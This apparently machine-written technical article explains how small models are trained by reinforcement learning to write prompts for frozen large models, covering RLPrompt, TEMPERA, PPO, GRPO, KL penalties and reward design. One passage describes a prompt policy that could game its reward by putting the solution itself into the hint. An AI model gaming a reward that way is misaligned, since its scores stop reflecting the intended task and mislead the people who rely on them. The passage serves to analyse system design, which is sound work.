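# Small models trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts for a frozen large model

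## How a small model can be trained on a frozen model's results

A large language model takes in text, called a prompt, and writes text in reply. The quality of the reply depends partly on how the prompt is worded. Adding an instruction, a few keywords or a hint about method can turn a wrong answer into a right one. People mostly write these additions by hand, but since 2022 several research groups have trained a second, much smaller language model to write them. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, gets a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. The small model's score depends on how well the large model performs with its additions. The large model is frozen, meaning that training does not change it.

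The large model, called the task model, is frozen, which means that training does not change its weights. The small model is called the prompt policy, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. In each training attempt, the prompt policy takes in a question x, such as a word problem in arithmetic, and writes a text z, such as "convert the hours to minutes first". The task model takes in x and z together and writes an answer y. A scoring rule compares y with the known solution and returns a reward R(x, y), which here is 1 for the right number and 0 for anything else. The rule does not score z itself, so a hint gets 1 if the task model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, however sensible the hint looks to a human reader.

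Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, write the goal as an average to maximise:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], where z ∼ π(z | x) and y ∼ p(y | x, z)

Here θ stands for the prompt policy's weights, the only values training can change. The policy writes z when given x with probability π(z | x), and the task model then answers y with probability p(y | x, z). The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from", and E is the average over questions, hints and answers.

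### Why leave the large model alone

Often the large model has to stay frozen, because companies sell their strongest models as services that take in text and return text, and they don't release the weights. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation, where prompting is the only way left to specialise the model. Even when the weights are public, Li and colleagues consider it computationally inefficient to fine-tune a large model for each use. They instead train prompt policies with 220 million to 750 million weights.

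In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to write prompts of two or five tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) for text classification. The five-token prompts beat hand-written ones on every dataset in their main comparison, although many were ungrammatical gibberish. Some of the gibberish kept much of its effect on other language models. If the best prompt can look like noise, people can't reliably judge a prompt by its phrasing, and it makes sense to choose prompts by measured results. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier and had little or no training in following instructions, so the finding may overstate how strangely a current model responds to wording.

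### Where ordinary training breaks down

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. The trainer works backwards from the final score through every intermediate step to compute how a tiny change in each weight would change the score. These sensitivities make up the gradient, which the trainer uses to adjust all the weights in the direction that improves the score. Every step has to be smooth, and the trainer needs access to the computation inside it.

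Here training cannot follow slopes from the reward back to θ, because the steps between them don't provide usable ones. The hint z is made of whole tokens. A tiny change in θ might raise the probability of the word "minutes" from 0.31 to 0.32, but the word in the hint either stays the same or changes to a different word, and neither gives a usable slope. The hint then goes to the task model, whose inner workings a customer cannot inspect. The task model's answer is also a string of discrete tokens, and the rule that marks it right or wrong has no slope either.

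Trying every prompt is also infeasible because, as Deng and colleagues note, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts.

### The policy gradient

The way round is to ask a different question. The trainer gives up on how the reward would change if the hint changed slightly, and asks how the average reward would change if the policy wrote each hint slightly more or less often. Probabilities do vary smoothly with θ. For a single question x, the average reward written out in full is

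J(θ) = Σ_z Σ_y π(z | x) · p(y | x, z) · R(x, y)

Take the gradient with respect to θ, written ∇. The task model's probability p and the reward R do not contain θ, so they pass through as constants:

∇J = Σ_z Σ_y ∇π(z | x) · p(y | x, z) · R(x, y)

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π = π · ∇log π. Putting that in turns the sum back into an average over hints and answers:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(z | x) ]

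The last line does not require the value of p or its gradient. The task model still determines which answers come back and how often, but the trainer only has to call the model and sample its answers. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the same derivation for any discrete choice that feeds into another function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the general principle that a policy gradient needs only samples from the environment, which for a prompt policy is the frozen model, and not the environment's derivative.

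The trainer samples some hints, collects their rewards, and adjusts θ to raise the log-probability of each hint in proportion to its reward. This basic rule is called REINFORCE. Because log π(z | x) is a sum over the hint's tokens, every token shares the credit. If a twenty-word hint worked because of one word, the update raises the probability of all twenty. The useful word stands out only over many samples, as it appears more often in hints that succeed.

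The estimate is correct on average and very noisy in any one batch. Suppose all rewards fall between 0.6 and 0.8. Every sampled hint then gets a push upwards, the worst included, and the preference for better hints emerges only from the small differences between pushes. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline b(x), a guess at the reward this question would earn anyway:

∇J = E[ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇log π(z | x) ]

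Subtracting the baseline b(x) from the reward introduces no bias. The probabilities of all possible hints sum to 1 whatever θ is, so the average of b(x) · ∇log π(z | x) equals b(x) times the gradient of 1, which is zero. The difference A = R − b is called the advantage. Training makes hints with a positive advantage more likely and hints with a negative advantage less likely. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) gives the ideal baseline as the policy's true expected reward on the question. This value is unknown, and the two dominant algorithms in this field differ mainly in how they estimate it.

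### PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains an extra network (the value function, or critic) to predict the expected reward, and uses its prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the trainer sampled it, and maximise the average of

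min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once a token has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, so there is no further gain in pushing it. The limit matters because PPO reuses each batch of samples for several updates. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

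Clipping slows the learning of unusual prompt wordings, even when they work. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update before clipping stops the increase, while a token already at 0.9 effectively has no limit.

### GRPO, with a worked example

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, dispenses with the critic. For each question the trainer samples a group of G outputs from the policy, here G hints, and compares them with one another. The advantage of hint i is

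A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the task model answers a question correctly with the first of four hints and wrongly with each of the other three, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the first reward and 0.0625 for each of the others. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.43.

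| Hint | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Each token of the first hint gets an advantage of +1.73, and each token of the other three gets −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero, so the success's positive advantage balances the combined negative advantages of the three failures. The clip from PPO then applies as before.

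The calculation doesn't show whether the first hint was better or just lucky. The task model samples its answers too, so a useless hint will sometimes precede a correct answer by chance. If all four hints were identical, their updates would cancel exactly. If they are worded differently but equally useless, the lucky one becomes more likely until later groups correct the error. A trainer can reduce this noise by drawing several answers per hint and averaging their rewards, but this requires more calls to the task model.

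Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested part of the formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies it as a source of bias because it gives questions different weights according to their difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect when rewards are right-or-wrong. Under that formula, a question answered correctly in one of four attempts gets 87% of the weight of one answered correctly half the time, compared with 75% without the division. The division can also be a problem with graded rewards because it magnifies trivial differences. For example, rewards of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500 give exactly the advantages in the table.

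DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that PPO at a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics benchmark, but came close to it after careful tuning. The usual argument for GRPO is that it saves memory by avoiding a critic, which, as Xu and Ding note, is typically as large as the policy. This saving matters less when the policy is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, and for a prompt policy each extra sample means another call to the task model.

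### When every reward is the same

Suppose all four hints had led to wrong answers. The mean reward is 0, so every reward minus the mean is also 0. The formula for the advantage then gives 0 divided by 0, which is set to 0 by convention. Four correct answers also give advantages of 0. In either case, the group has used four calls to the task model and the policy has learned nothing from it.

Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick give the chance that G attempts all succeed or all fail as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. That is 32% for p = 0.25 and four hints, and 66% for p = 0.05 and eight hints. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous across the 215,608 problems of a mathematics dataset with recorded success rates. Xu and Ding found that the share of wasted samples rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during one GRPO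 run. Both results come from models learning to solve mathematics problems themselves. A prompt policy may well have unanimous groups more often, because it can only change the hint, and the task model will always solve or always fail some problems whatever the hint.

One remedy is to discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both successes and failures. Adding this step raised the *DAPO* system's score from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the filtering held accuracy back after about 75 training steps and required substantially more computation. Its explanation is that filtering can remove the correct responses from a comparison and leave only poor ones. But *DAPO* discards whole groups, so the two experiments may have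 tested different procedures. Either way, filtering requires extra sampling. By Xu and Ding's formula, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is 3 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.1.

Choosing the questions in advance takes less compute. For one task, Asawa and colleagues cut 100 training problems to 56 by removing those beyond the task model's abilities. A supervised warm start, meaning ordinary training on example hints before reinforcement learning, can also help, because a policy that already writes passable hints is more likely to produce an occasional success on a hard question. Graded rewards, such as the overlap between a generated summary and a human one, seldom tie exactly, so they mostly avoid the problem.

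### The KL penalty

A policy that chases reward alone can drift into text that no longer resembles language. The common restraint is a deduction that grows as the policy departs from its starting version π₀. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to train language models on human judgments, and Li and colleagues carried it over to prompt policies:

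r(x, z) = R(x, y) − β · log( π(z | x) / π₀(z | x) )

If the policy has become ten times as likely to write some hint as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the hint's reward by 0.23. Averaged over hints, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the penalty its name. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) says that β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure, and that the penalty almost always sacrifices some reward. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during some runs, raising it when the policy had drifted past a target distance and lowering it when the policy was closer.

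GRPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the training objective rather than from the reward. The penalty therefore supplies the only gradient when all or none of a group's samples succeed, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. That gradient pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

The right strength for the penalty depends on what the prompts are for. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. For a prompt policy, the penalty keeps hints readable, and the gibberish prompts that Deng and colleagues found suggest that readability and reward can conflict.

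### One prompt for the task, or one for each question

So far the policy has written a per-question prompt, a fresh hint z for every input x. It can instead write a per-task prompt, one fixed text that goes in front of every question of a given kind. The mathematics barely changes. The policy becomes π(z), without x, and the natural reward for a candidate prompt is its average score over a batch of questions. But questions differ in difficulty, so a prompt tested on easy ones would look better than it is. Before GRPO existed, Deng and colleagues dealt with this by standardising rewards separately for each input, using the same subtraction and division that GRPO uses.

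The practical differences between per-task and per-question policies are larger. Once training has found a good per-task prompt, the policy is no longer needed, and anyone can read the prompt, check it and paste it in by hand. A per-question policy has to run every time the task model does, but it can fit the prompt to each question. For example, it can name the one tax rule that matters for a particular return, whereas a fixed prompt would have to list every rule.

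### How much of the task model is open to view

The derivation requires only a reward, but different rewards need different levels of access to the task model. Under strict black-box access, the trainer can only send text to the model and read the text it returns. A classification answer can then be scored only as right or wrong, which causes the problems with tied rewards.

Some interfaces return probabilities as well as text. Deng and colleagues describe their task model as a black-box function, but their reward for classification is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong label. Suppose a change of prompt raises the correct label's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers a wrong label's from 0.70 to 0.55. The answer is still wrong, so a reward based only on the text stays at 0. The probability-based reward rises from −0.40 to −0.10, which gives the policy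 something to learn from. Results obtained this way may not carry over to a service that returns only text.

A researcher who has the model's files can also read its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes between taking in a prompt and producing an answer, and use them as input to the policy. With full access, the researcher can also compute gradients and use them to tune "soft prompts", strings of numbers that take the place of words. Deng and colleagues note that people cannot easily interpret soft prompts and that they do not work with other models.

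For any system of this kind, it helps to know what input the policy receives, what it may write, and exactly what the reward measures. These matter most in combination. If the policy sees the question, can write anything, and is rewarded whenever the final answer is correct, it can score well by solving the question itself and putting the solution in the hint, so that the task model only has to copy it.

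## RLPrompt: one short prompt for a whole classification task

Deng and colleagues published RLPrompt in May 2022. It produces one prompt of two or five tokens for each task. Its main use is few-shot classification, where a user has only a handful of labelled examples per category and wants a language model to classify other inputs.

The task model in the classification experiments is RoBERTa-large, a masked language model, which means it was trained to fill in blanks in text. To classify a film review, the user adds "It was ___." after the review and compares the probabilities RoBERTa assigns to "great" and "terrible" in the blank. "It was" is a hand-written prompt, and RLPrompt searches for a better one. One prompt it found is "VERY Absolutely", which makes the input the review followed by "VERY Absolutely ___."

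Deng and colleagues built the prompt policy by inserting a small network with one hidden layer into distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights. Training changes only the 3.1 million weights of the inserted network, so distilGPT-2 also stays frozen. The policy's only input is the placeholder word "classification", and it never receives a review. It picks the prompt's tokens one at a time, each given the ones before it.

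At each training step, the policy samples 16 prompts, and RoBERTa classifies every training example with each one. Training takes 6,000 steps for two-token prompts and 12,000 for five-token prompts. On a two-category task, the longer run involves scoring about six million examples and takes roughly four hours on one graphics card. The experimenters then keep the prompts that do best on a separate validation set and no longer need the policy.

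### Soft Q-learning

The inserted layer starts untrained, and nobody has example prompts for a supervised warm start. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, argue that a plain policy gradient usually fails without a warm start, because nearly all the early samples are gibberish that earns no reward. RLPrompt extends their work, which adapted a different method, soft Q-learning, from robotics to text and used it to train a prompt generator that steers the topic of a frozen model's output.

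In Q-learning, Q(s, a) is the best future reward available after adding token a to the unfinished prompt s. The soft version also rewards the policy for staying random. With that bonus included, the best policy picks tokens with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all the tokens a′ in the vocabulary. A language model already uses this formula to turn its raw token scores, called logits, into probabilities. The trainer can therefore treat the logits as Q-values, and doesn't need a separate critic. If V is the logarithm of the sum at the first token, then for a complete prompt z with reward R(z) the best policy satisfies

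log π(z) = R(z) − V

Training shrinks the squared difference between the two sides. Suppose V is 20 and a prompt gets a reward of 15. The right-hand side is then −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. If the policy writes this prompt only 0.1% of the time, the update makes it more likely. The final reward enters this equation directly, so training doesn't require an estimate of how good a half-finished prompt is. Each update also adjusts the score of every token in the vocabulary, whereas ordinary Q-learning adjusts only the score of the token that the policy picked.

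Soft Q-learning trains the policy to make a prompt e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as one whose reward is lower by 1. The policy therefore keeps trying alternatives, whereas an unconstrained policy gradient would push the probability of the best prompt towards 1. How widely the policy explores depends on the scale of the rewards. For classification, Deng and colleagues multiply all rewards by 5, so a difference of 1 in the original reward makes a prompt about 148 times as likely.

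### The classification reward

The reward depends on the gap between the right label's probability and that of the most likely wrong one, which is negative when the prediction is wrong and positive when it is right. For each training example it is

R = 180 × gap if the prediction is wrong, and 200 × gap if it is right

The two multipliers were tuned on the validation set. If RoBERTa gives 0.45 to the right label and 0.55 to the wrong one, the gap is −0.10 and the reward is −18. If another prompt changes these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, the gap is 0.20 and the reward is +40. The prompt's reward is the average over the training examples.

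The formula, which Deng and colleagues call a piecewise reward, has no jump at the boundary between wrong and right. Both branches equal zero when the gap is zero, and only the slope changes there, becoming 11% steeper. A prompt that moves an example from just wrong (a gap of −0.01) to just right (+0.01) raises the reward from −1.8 to +2.0, and a single multiplier of 190 would give the same rise of 3.8. Deng and colleagues nevertheless say that the reward's purpose is to mark out desirable behaviour with a "large sudden increase", and their later summary for general readers describes it as a "sparse, qualitative bonus".

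The steeper slope can even work against accuracy. Moving an example's gap from −0.05 to +0.05 corrects an error and adds 19 points to the reward, which is less than the 20 points added by widening the gap from 0.50 to 0.60 on an example that was already right.

Deng and colleagues nevertheless report that the piecewise design helped. They trained five-token prompts for distilRoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of RoBERTa-large, on one sentiment dataset and one news dataset, with five random seeds for each version of the reward. With the piecewise reward, the runs found strong prompts more consistently and had higher average accuracy. An 11% change of slope seems too small to explain this. They also describe the bonus as a reward for reaching a certain accuracy on each class, but the formula has no such term. The reward used in those runs may have included something missing from the formula,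 or five seeds may be too few to separate a real effect from luck.

### Normalizing rewards for each input

Deng and colleagues also applied RLPrompt to sentiment transfer, the task of rewriting a negative review as a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping its content. Here the task model is a version of GPT-2, which writes text from left to right. Other models score the output on how much of the original content survives and how strongly the new text expresses the target sentiment, and the reward is the sum of these two scores.

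Some sentences are much easier to rewrite than others. Suppose the policy writes four prompts for an easy sentence, with rewards of 80, 82, 84 and 86, and four for a hard sentence, with rewards of 20, 40, 60 and 80. A reward of 80 is the worst for the easy sentence but the best for the hard one. Deng and colleagues therefore replace each reward with its z-score among the rewards for the same input, as GRPO later did to compute its advantages. The 80 becomes −1.34 for the easy sentence and +1.34 for the hard one.

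The RLPrompt paper tests the effect of reward normalization by training prompts for distilGPT-2 with and without it, using five seeds each. Without normalization, training easily collapsed at the original settings, so the researchers shifted the scale of the raw rewards to make the comparison fairer. The normalized runs still scored higher and varied less from seed to seed. This evidence is firmer than the evidence for the piecewise reward, because normalization fixes an identifiable fault and the unnormalized version had its own tuning.

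In classification, RLPrompt scores every prompt on the same examples, so no prompt gains from getting easier ones. It normalizes rewards across the 16 prompts in a batch, which mainly keeps their scale steady. This also cancels the overall size of the 180 and 200 multipliers, so only their ratio matters.

### Classification results

The experiments used 16 training and 16 validation examples per category. Deng and colleagues drew five sets of examples for each dataset and trained three times on each set. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the five-token prompts classified 92.5% of test sentences correctly, compared with 82.8% for the hand-written prompt "It was". Over the seven main datasets they averaged 75.8%, compared with 69.5% for fine-tuning, which adjusts all of RoBERTa's weights on the same few examples. Fine-tuning was more accurate on two of the seven. RLPrompt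 was only slightly ahead of its closest competitor, which combined ordinary words with 50 soft tokens.

Trained prompts help partly by making up for a poor choice of label words. When Deng and colleagues replaced "terrible" and "great" with "negative" and "positive" on SST-2, the hand-written prompt's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 76.8%, while newly trained prompts stayed at about 92%. They report similar robustness on AG's News, a set of news articles in four topics, but the results there are weaker. Changing the label words "World, Sports, Business, Tech" to near-synonyms cut the trained prompts' accuracy from 77.6% to 65.3%, and with either set of label words they beat the hand-written prompt by less than two points.

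Fine-tuning was the most accurate method on four further datasets, most of which have many categories. The table gives the percentage of test items each method classified correctly.

| Dataset | Categories | Hand-written prompt | RLPrompt, 5 tokens | Soft prompt, 5 tokens | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 2 | 51.5 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 31.8 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 83.9 |
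| Yahoo (topics of questions) | 10 | 18.1 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| DBPedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 14 | 59.2 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 97.7 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the advantage of fine-tuning to the amount of data, since 16 examples for each of Yahoo's ten categories make 160, while SST-2 has only 32. But Subj also has 32 examples, and fine-tuning beat RLPrompt there by almost eight points. Another factor may be how well RoBERTa could already do each task with a hand-written prompt. On SST-2 it was right more than 80% of the time, so a better prompt only had to bring out an existing ability. On Subj it did barely better than chance, and on Yahoo it was right less than 20% of the time. RLPrompt improved both scores by about 30 points, more than it did on SST-2, but fine-tuning raised them even more.

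A five-token prompt can also hold only a little information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 78 bits, about as much as ten typed characters. That is enough to point the model towards a kind of answer, but not to describe the boundaries between ten categories. Longer prompts did not reliably help, though. Going from two tokens to five raised the score on DBPedia from 76.0 to 84.6, left Yahoo unchanged and slightly lowered the scores on the other two datasets.

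### Sentiment transfer results

For sentiment transfer, Deng and colleagues score each rewritten sentence by multiplying its ratings for content, style and fluency, then average the scores over all sentences. With GPT-2-xl, which has 1.5 billion weights, RLPrompt's trained prompts scored 61.4 out of 100. Hand-written prompts averaged 53.4, and five random tokens scored 34.7. Another system, DiRR, which uses reinforcement learning to change all the weights of a GPT-2 model, scored 59.6. Five human judges rated DiRR's outputs slightly higher than RLPrompt's, and both higher than those from the hand-written prompts.

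The average of 53.4 comes from only three hand-written prompts, which scored 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4. The three trained prompts scored 62.8, 58.9 and 62.6. The best hand-written prompt, which Deng and colleagues took from earlier work, scored slightly higher than the average trained prompt, so reinforcement learning didn't improve much on a good human prompt. But its results were more consistent. All three trained prompts came within four points of the best hand-written one, while a person who wrote a single instruction without testing it could easily have ended up 12 or 15 points below it.

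To get these scores, the experimenters sampled 32 rewrites of each sentence with each prompting method and kept the one with the highest reward. The comparison between prompts is fair, but a user who takes GPT-2's first answer should expect lower scores with every prompt.

### Unreadable prompts

One of the trained prompts for turning negative reviews positive reads "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". To see how much performance would drop with readable prompts, Deng and colleagues trained some while restricting the policy's choice of each token to the 20 that GPT-2 rated most probable at that point. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, fell from 254,000 to 82, but the joint score also fell, from 61.4 to 46.7. Nearly all of the loss was in content preservation. One of the fluent prompts was "I love my life (". The loss makes sense, because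 a cheerful opening makes GPT-2 more likely to write something cheerful but includes no instruction to keep the meaning of the review.

This is weaker evidence against readable prompts than it looks. The best hand-written prompt, which includes the words "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive", is fluent and scored 62.3, but it is much longer than five tokens. The experiment shows that forcing fluency lowers the score considerably when the policy has only five tokens. In *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed the part of soft Q-learning that rewards randomness. The standard version leaves every token some chance of selection, however poor it is, while theirs excludes unlikely tokens altogether. They report prompts that are more natural than RLPrompt's and perform better, so some of the gibberish probably came from the training method.

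The classification prompts for film and product reviews are full of words such as "absolutely", "downright" and "totally", which naturally come before a strong opinion. After noticing this, Deng and colleagues tried some of these words as prompts by hand, and the single word "Absolutely" scored 91.7% on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, within a point of the trained five-token prompts. Other prompts have no such explanation, including the string "imentariesariesaryary", which reached 80% on AG's News.

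The trained prompts also work with models other than the one that supplied the reward. In tests across several sizes of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two-token classification prompts from a smaller model did about as well on a larger one, and sometimes better, but prompts from larger models lost much of their accuracy on smaller ones. Deng and colleagues suggest training a prompt on a small model, which takes less computation, and applying it to a large one. Their sentiment transfer results weaken the case for this, because hand-written prompts generally did better on the two largest GPT-2 models than the learned prompts tested across models.

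The ability to transfer between models is still an advantage over soft prompts. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports that soft prompts fit only models whose internal vectors have the same length as the original model's, and that they mostly fail even on those. Converting them into words doesn't solve this. For soft prompts trained on BERT-base, an older relative of RoBERTa, replacing each vector with the nearest word cut accuracy on a test of factual recall from 48% to 1%.

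Later work found that unreadable prompts can carry over to chat models too. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), researchers optimised 100 prompts on Vicuna, an open chat model, to be mostly unintelligible but have the same effect as ordinary prompts. They then tried the prompts on other open and commercial models, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies answered the original request. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the prompts got the top rating. This supports the general finding about transfer, but it doesn't show that RLPrompt's own prompts would help a chat model classify anything, because these prompts came from a different method and replaced ordinary requests.

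### Access and scale

The classification reward requires the probability of every label. If a service returns only text, the user would have to reward each prompt for its accuracy on the training examples instead. With 32 examples, accuracy changes in steps of about three percentage points, so many prompts would tie. The sentiment transfer reward doesn't require these probabilities, because other models compute it from the finished text.

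Deng and colleagues did not test anything as large as GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights are more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2-xl's. Their task models also had no training in following instructions. On SST-5, where the task is to sort film reviews into five grades, a full written description of the task did worse than the two-word prompt "It was". A model that can follow such a description gives the prompt writer many more options than five tokens before a blank. RLPrompt's results don't show how much a trained policy would add to a well-written instruction for that kind of model.

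## TEMPERA: editing the prompt for each question

RLPrompt finds one prompt and uses it for every input. *TEMPERA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy to adjust the prompt for each question. Before the task model answers, the policy takes a human-written prompt and makes eight small edits from a fixed menu, without writing any text of its own. As in RLPrompt's main experiments, the task model is RoBERTa-large and the tasks are few-shot classification, so the two systems' scores can be compared.

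### The menu of edits

The starting prompt consists of a written instruction, four labeled examples, and the label words whose probabilities RoBERTa compares, such as "positive" and "negative". Each edit changes one of these parts.

The system first cuts the instruction into phrases. The policy can then swap two phrases, delete one, or add one. In the paper's illustration, adding a phrase means repeating one. For example, a swap turns "Given text, classify whether it is good or bad" into "Classify whether it is good or bad, given text". An instruction with l phrases allows l(l − 1)/2 swaps, l deletions and l additions, so one with four phrases allows 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 edits.

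The prompt contains four examples from a pool of 16. The policy can exchange two of them with each other, or exchange one for an unused example from the pool. Zhang and colleagues count nN − n(n − 1)/2 exchanges for n examples and a pool of N, which gives 58 here. A direct count gives 54, with 6 exchanges within the prompt and 4 × 12 with the pool. The formula seems to include the four cases of exchanging an example with itself, which the method doesn't allow.

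The policy can also change the label words, separately for each example and for the question itself. In one film-review prompt, it replaced "positive" and "negative" with "great" and "terrible".

Excluding label words, the policy chooses each edit from about 72 options, while RLPrompt chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The starting prompt works reasonably well, so even an untrained policy produces prompts with informative scores. But the policy can only rearrange material that people have supplied. For QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the paper lists an instruction to answer "yes" if two sentences are paraphrases. No series of swaps and deletions could turn this into a correct description of the task.

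Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *StablePrompt*, also criticise the predefined menu for limiting what the policy can find. But *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses one. Its policy chooses among ready-made ways of transforming a prompt for a frozen code-writing model, and the reward depends on whether the resulting program passes tests.

### What the policy sees

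Before each edit, RoBERTa processes the current prompt and the question, and the policy receives the model's last hidden states. TEMPERA therefore doesn't work with black-box access, unlike RLPrompt. The survey *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) draws the same contrast. TEMPERA needs the hidden states after training too, because the policy edits the prompt for every new question. With eight edits, each question takes nine runs of RoBERTa, one before each edit and one for the answer.

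The policy is a three-layer network that uses attention, which gives some inputs more weight than others. It compares the candidate examples with the current question, which Zhang and colleagues say helps it favour examples with a similar meaning. They train it with PPO, and the critic shares most of the policy's network.

They also describe three techniques as crucial to making the training work:

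- **Normalizing the hidden states.** These vectors may differ very little from one input to the next, so the system subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation.
- **Normalizing the rewards for each training example.** As in RLPrompt's sentiment transfer experiments, this puts the rewards for different inputs on a similar scale.
- **Showing the policy its earlier edits.** A policy that sees only the current state can get stuck in a loop, making a change, undoing it and making it again.

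The paper doesn't report any runs without these techniques, so their individual effects are unknown.

### A reward for every edit

To score a prompt, TEMPERA adapts RLPrompt's reward and uses the logarithms of the label probabilities:

s = 2.0 · log P(right label) − 1.8 · log P(most likely wrong label)

The reward for an edit is the change in this score, r_t = s_t − s_(t−1). Suppose the policy makes three edits to the prompt for a favourable review, and the probability of "great" moves from 0.40 to 0.55, then 0.50, then 0.70.

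| Prompt | P(great) | P(terrible) | Score | Reward for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.91 | |
| After edit 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 | +1.15 |
| After edit 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| After edit 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.45 | +1.59 |

The rewards add up to 2.36, which is the final score minus the starting score, 1.45 − (−0.91). The scores in between cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. An edit that lowers the score, as the second one does here, therefore doesn't reduce the total reward if a later edit more than makes up for it.

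A single reward after the last edit would give the same total, but it would not show which of the eight edits had helped. If the reward at every step were the score itself, the total would depend on the quality of all the intermediate prompts, even though only the last one matters.

The sum is approximate because training discounts later rewards by 1% per edit. An improvement at the eighth edit counts for 93% as much as the same improvement at the first.

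### Few-shot results and the lead over RLPrompt

Zhang and colleagues trained TEMPERA on 16 examples per category and averaged the results over four random seeds. They report that it beat RLPrompt on four of five datasets, but their RLPrompt scores match those in the first version of the RLPrompt paper, which used two-token prompts. Deng and colleagues later reported higher scores with five tokens. The table gives the percentage of test items each method classified correctly.

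| Dataset | Fine-tuning | RLPrompt, first version | RLPrompt, later version | TEMPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.6 | 90.1 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 88.7 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 92.6 |
| MR (film reviews) | 67.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.0 |
| CR (product reviews) | 73.3 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| AG News (news topics) | 84.9 | 77.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 |

Compared with RLPrompt's later scores, TEMPERA is behind on SST-2 and Yelp and ahead on the other three datasets. On SST-2, it goes from 1.8 points ahead to 0.6 behind, a deficit well within the standard deviation of 2.0 between TEMPERA's runs. The two methods' averages over the four review datasets are within 0.2 points of each other. TEMPERA's only large advantage is 5.3 points on AG News. In 2024, Kwon and colleagues still listed RLPrompt's older SST-2 score of 90.1.

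Even the AG News result doesn't show that editing was responsible, because TEMPERA's prompts contain an instruction and four labelled examples, while RLPrompt's contain a few tokens. The natural control would be the starting prompt with no edits, but the paper reports no score for it. It does report AG News scores for the instruction alone (54.8%) and for a randomly chosen example alone (74.9%).

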